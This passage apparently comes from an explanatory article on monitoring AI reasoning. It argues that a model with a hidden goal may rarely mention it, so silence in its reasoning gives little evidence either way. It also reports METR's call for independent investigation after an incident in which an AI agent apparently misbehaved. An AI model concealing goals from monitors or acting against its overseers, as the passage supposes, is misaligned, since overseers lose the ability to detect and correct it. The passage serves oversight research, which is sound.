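If a model with the goal would mention it only 20 per cent of the time, the same silence leaves the probability almost unchanged, at 0.09. A mention would still raise it to 0.31. Reasoning that is harder to monitor can therefore still provide evidence that a model has the goal, but very little evidence that it doesn't.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants future investigations to answer, including whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. Transcripts of a single incident can't settle either question. Investigators would have to put the same model in new situations to answer the first and get the training records to answer the second.
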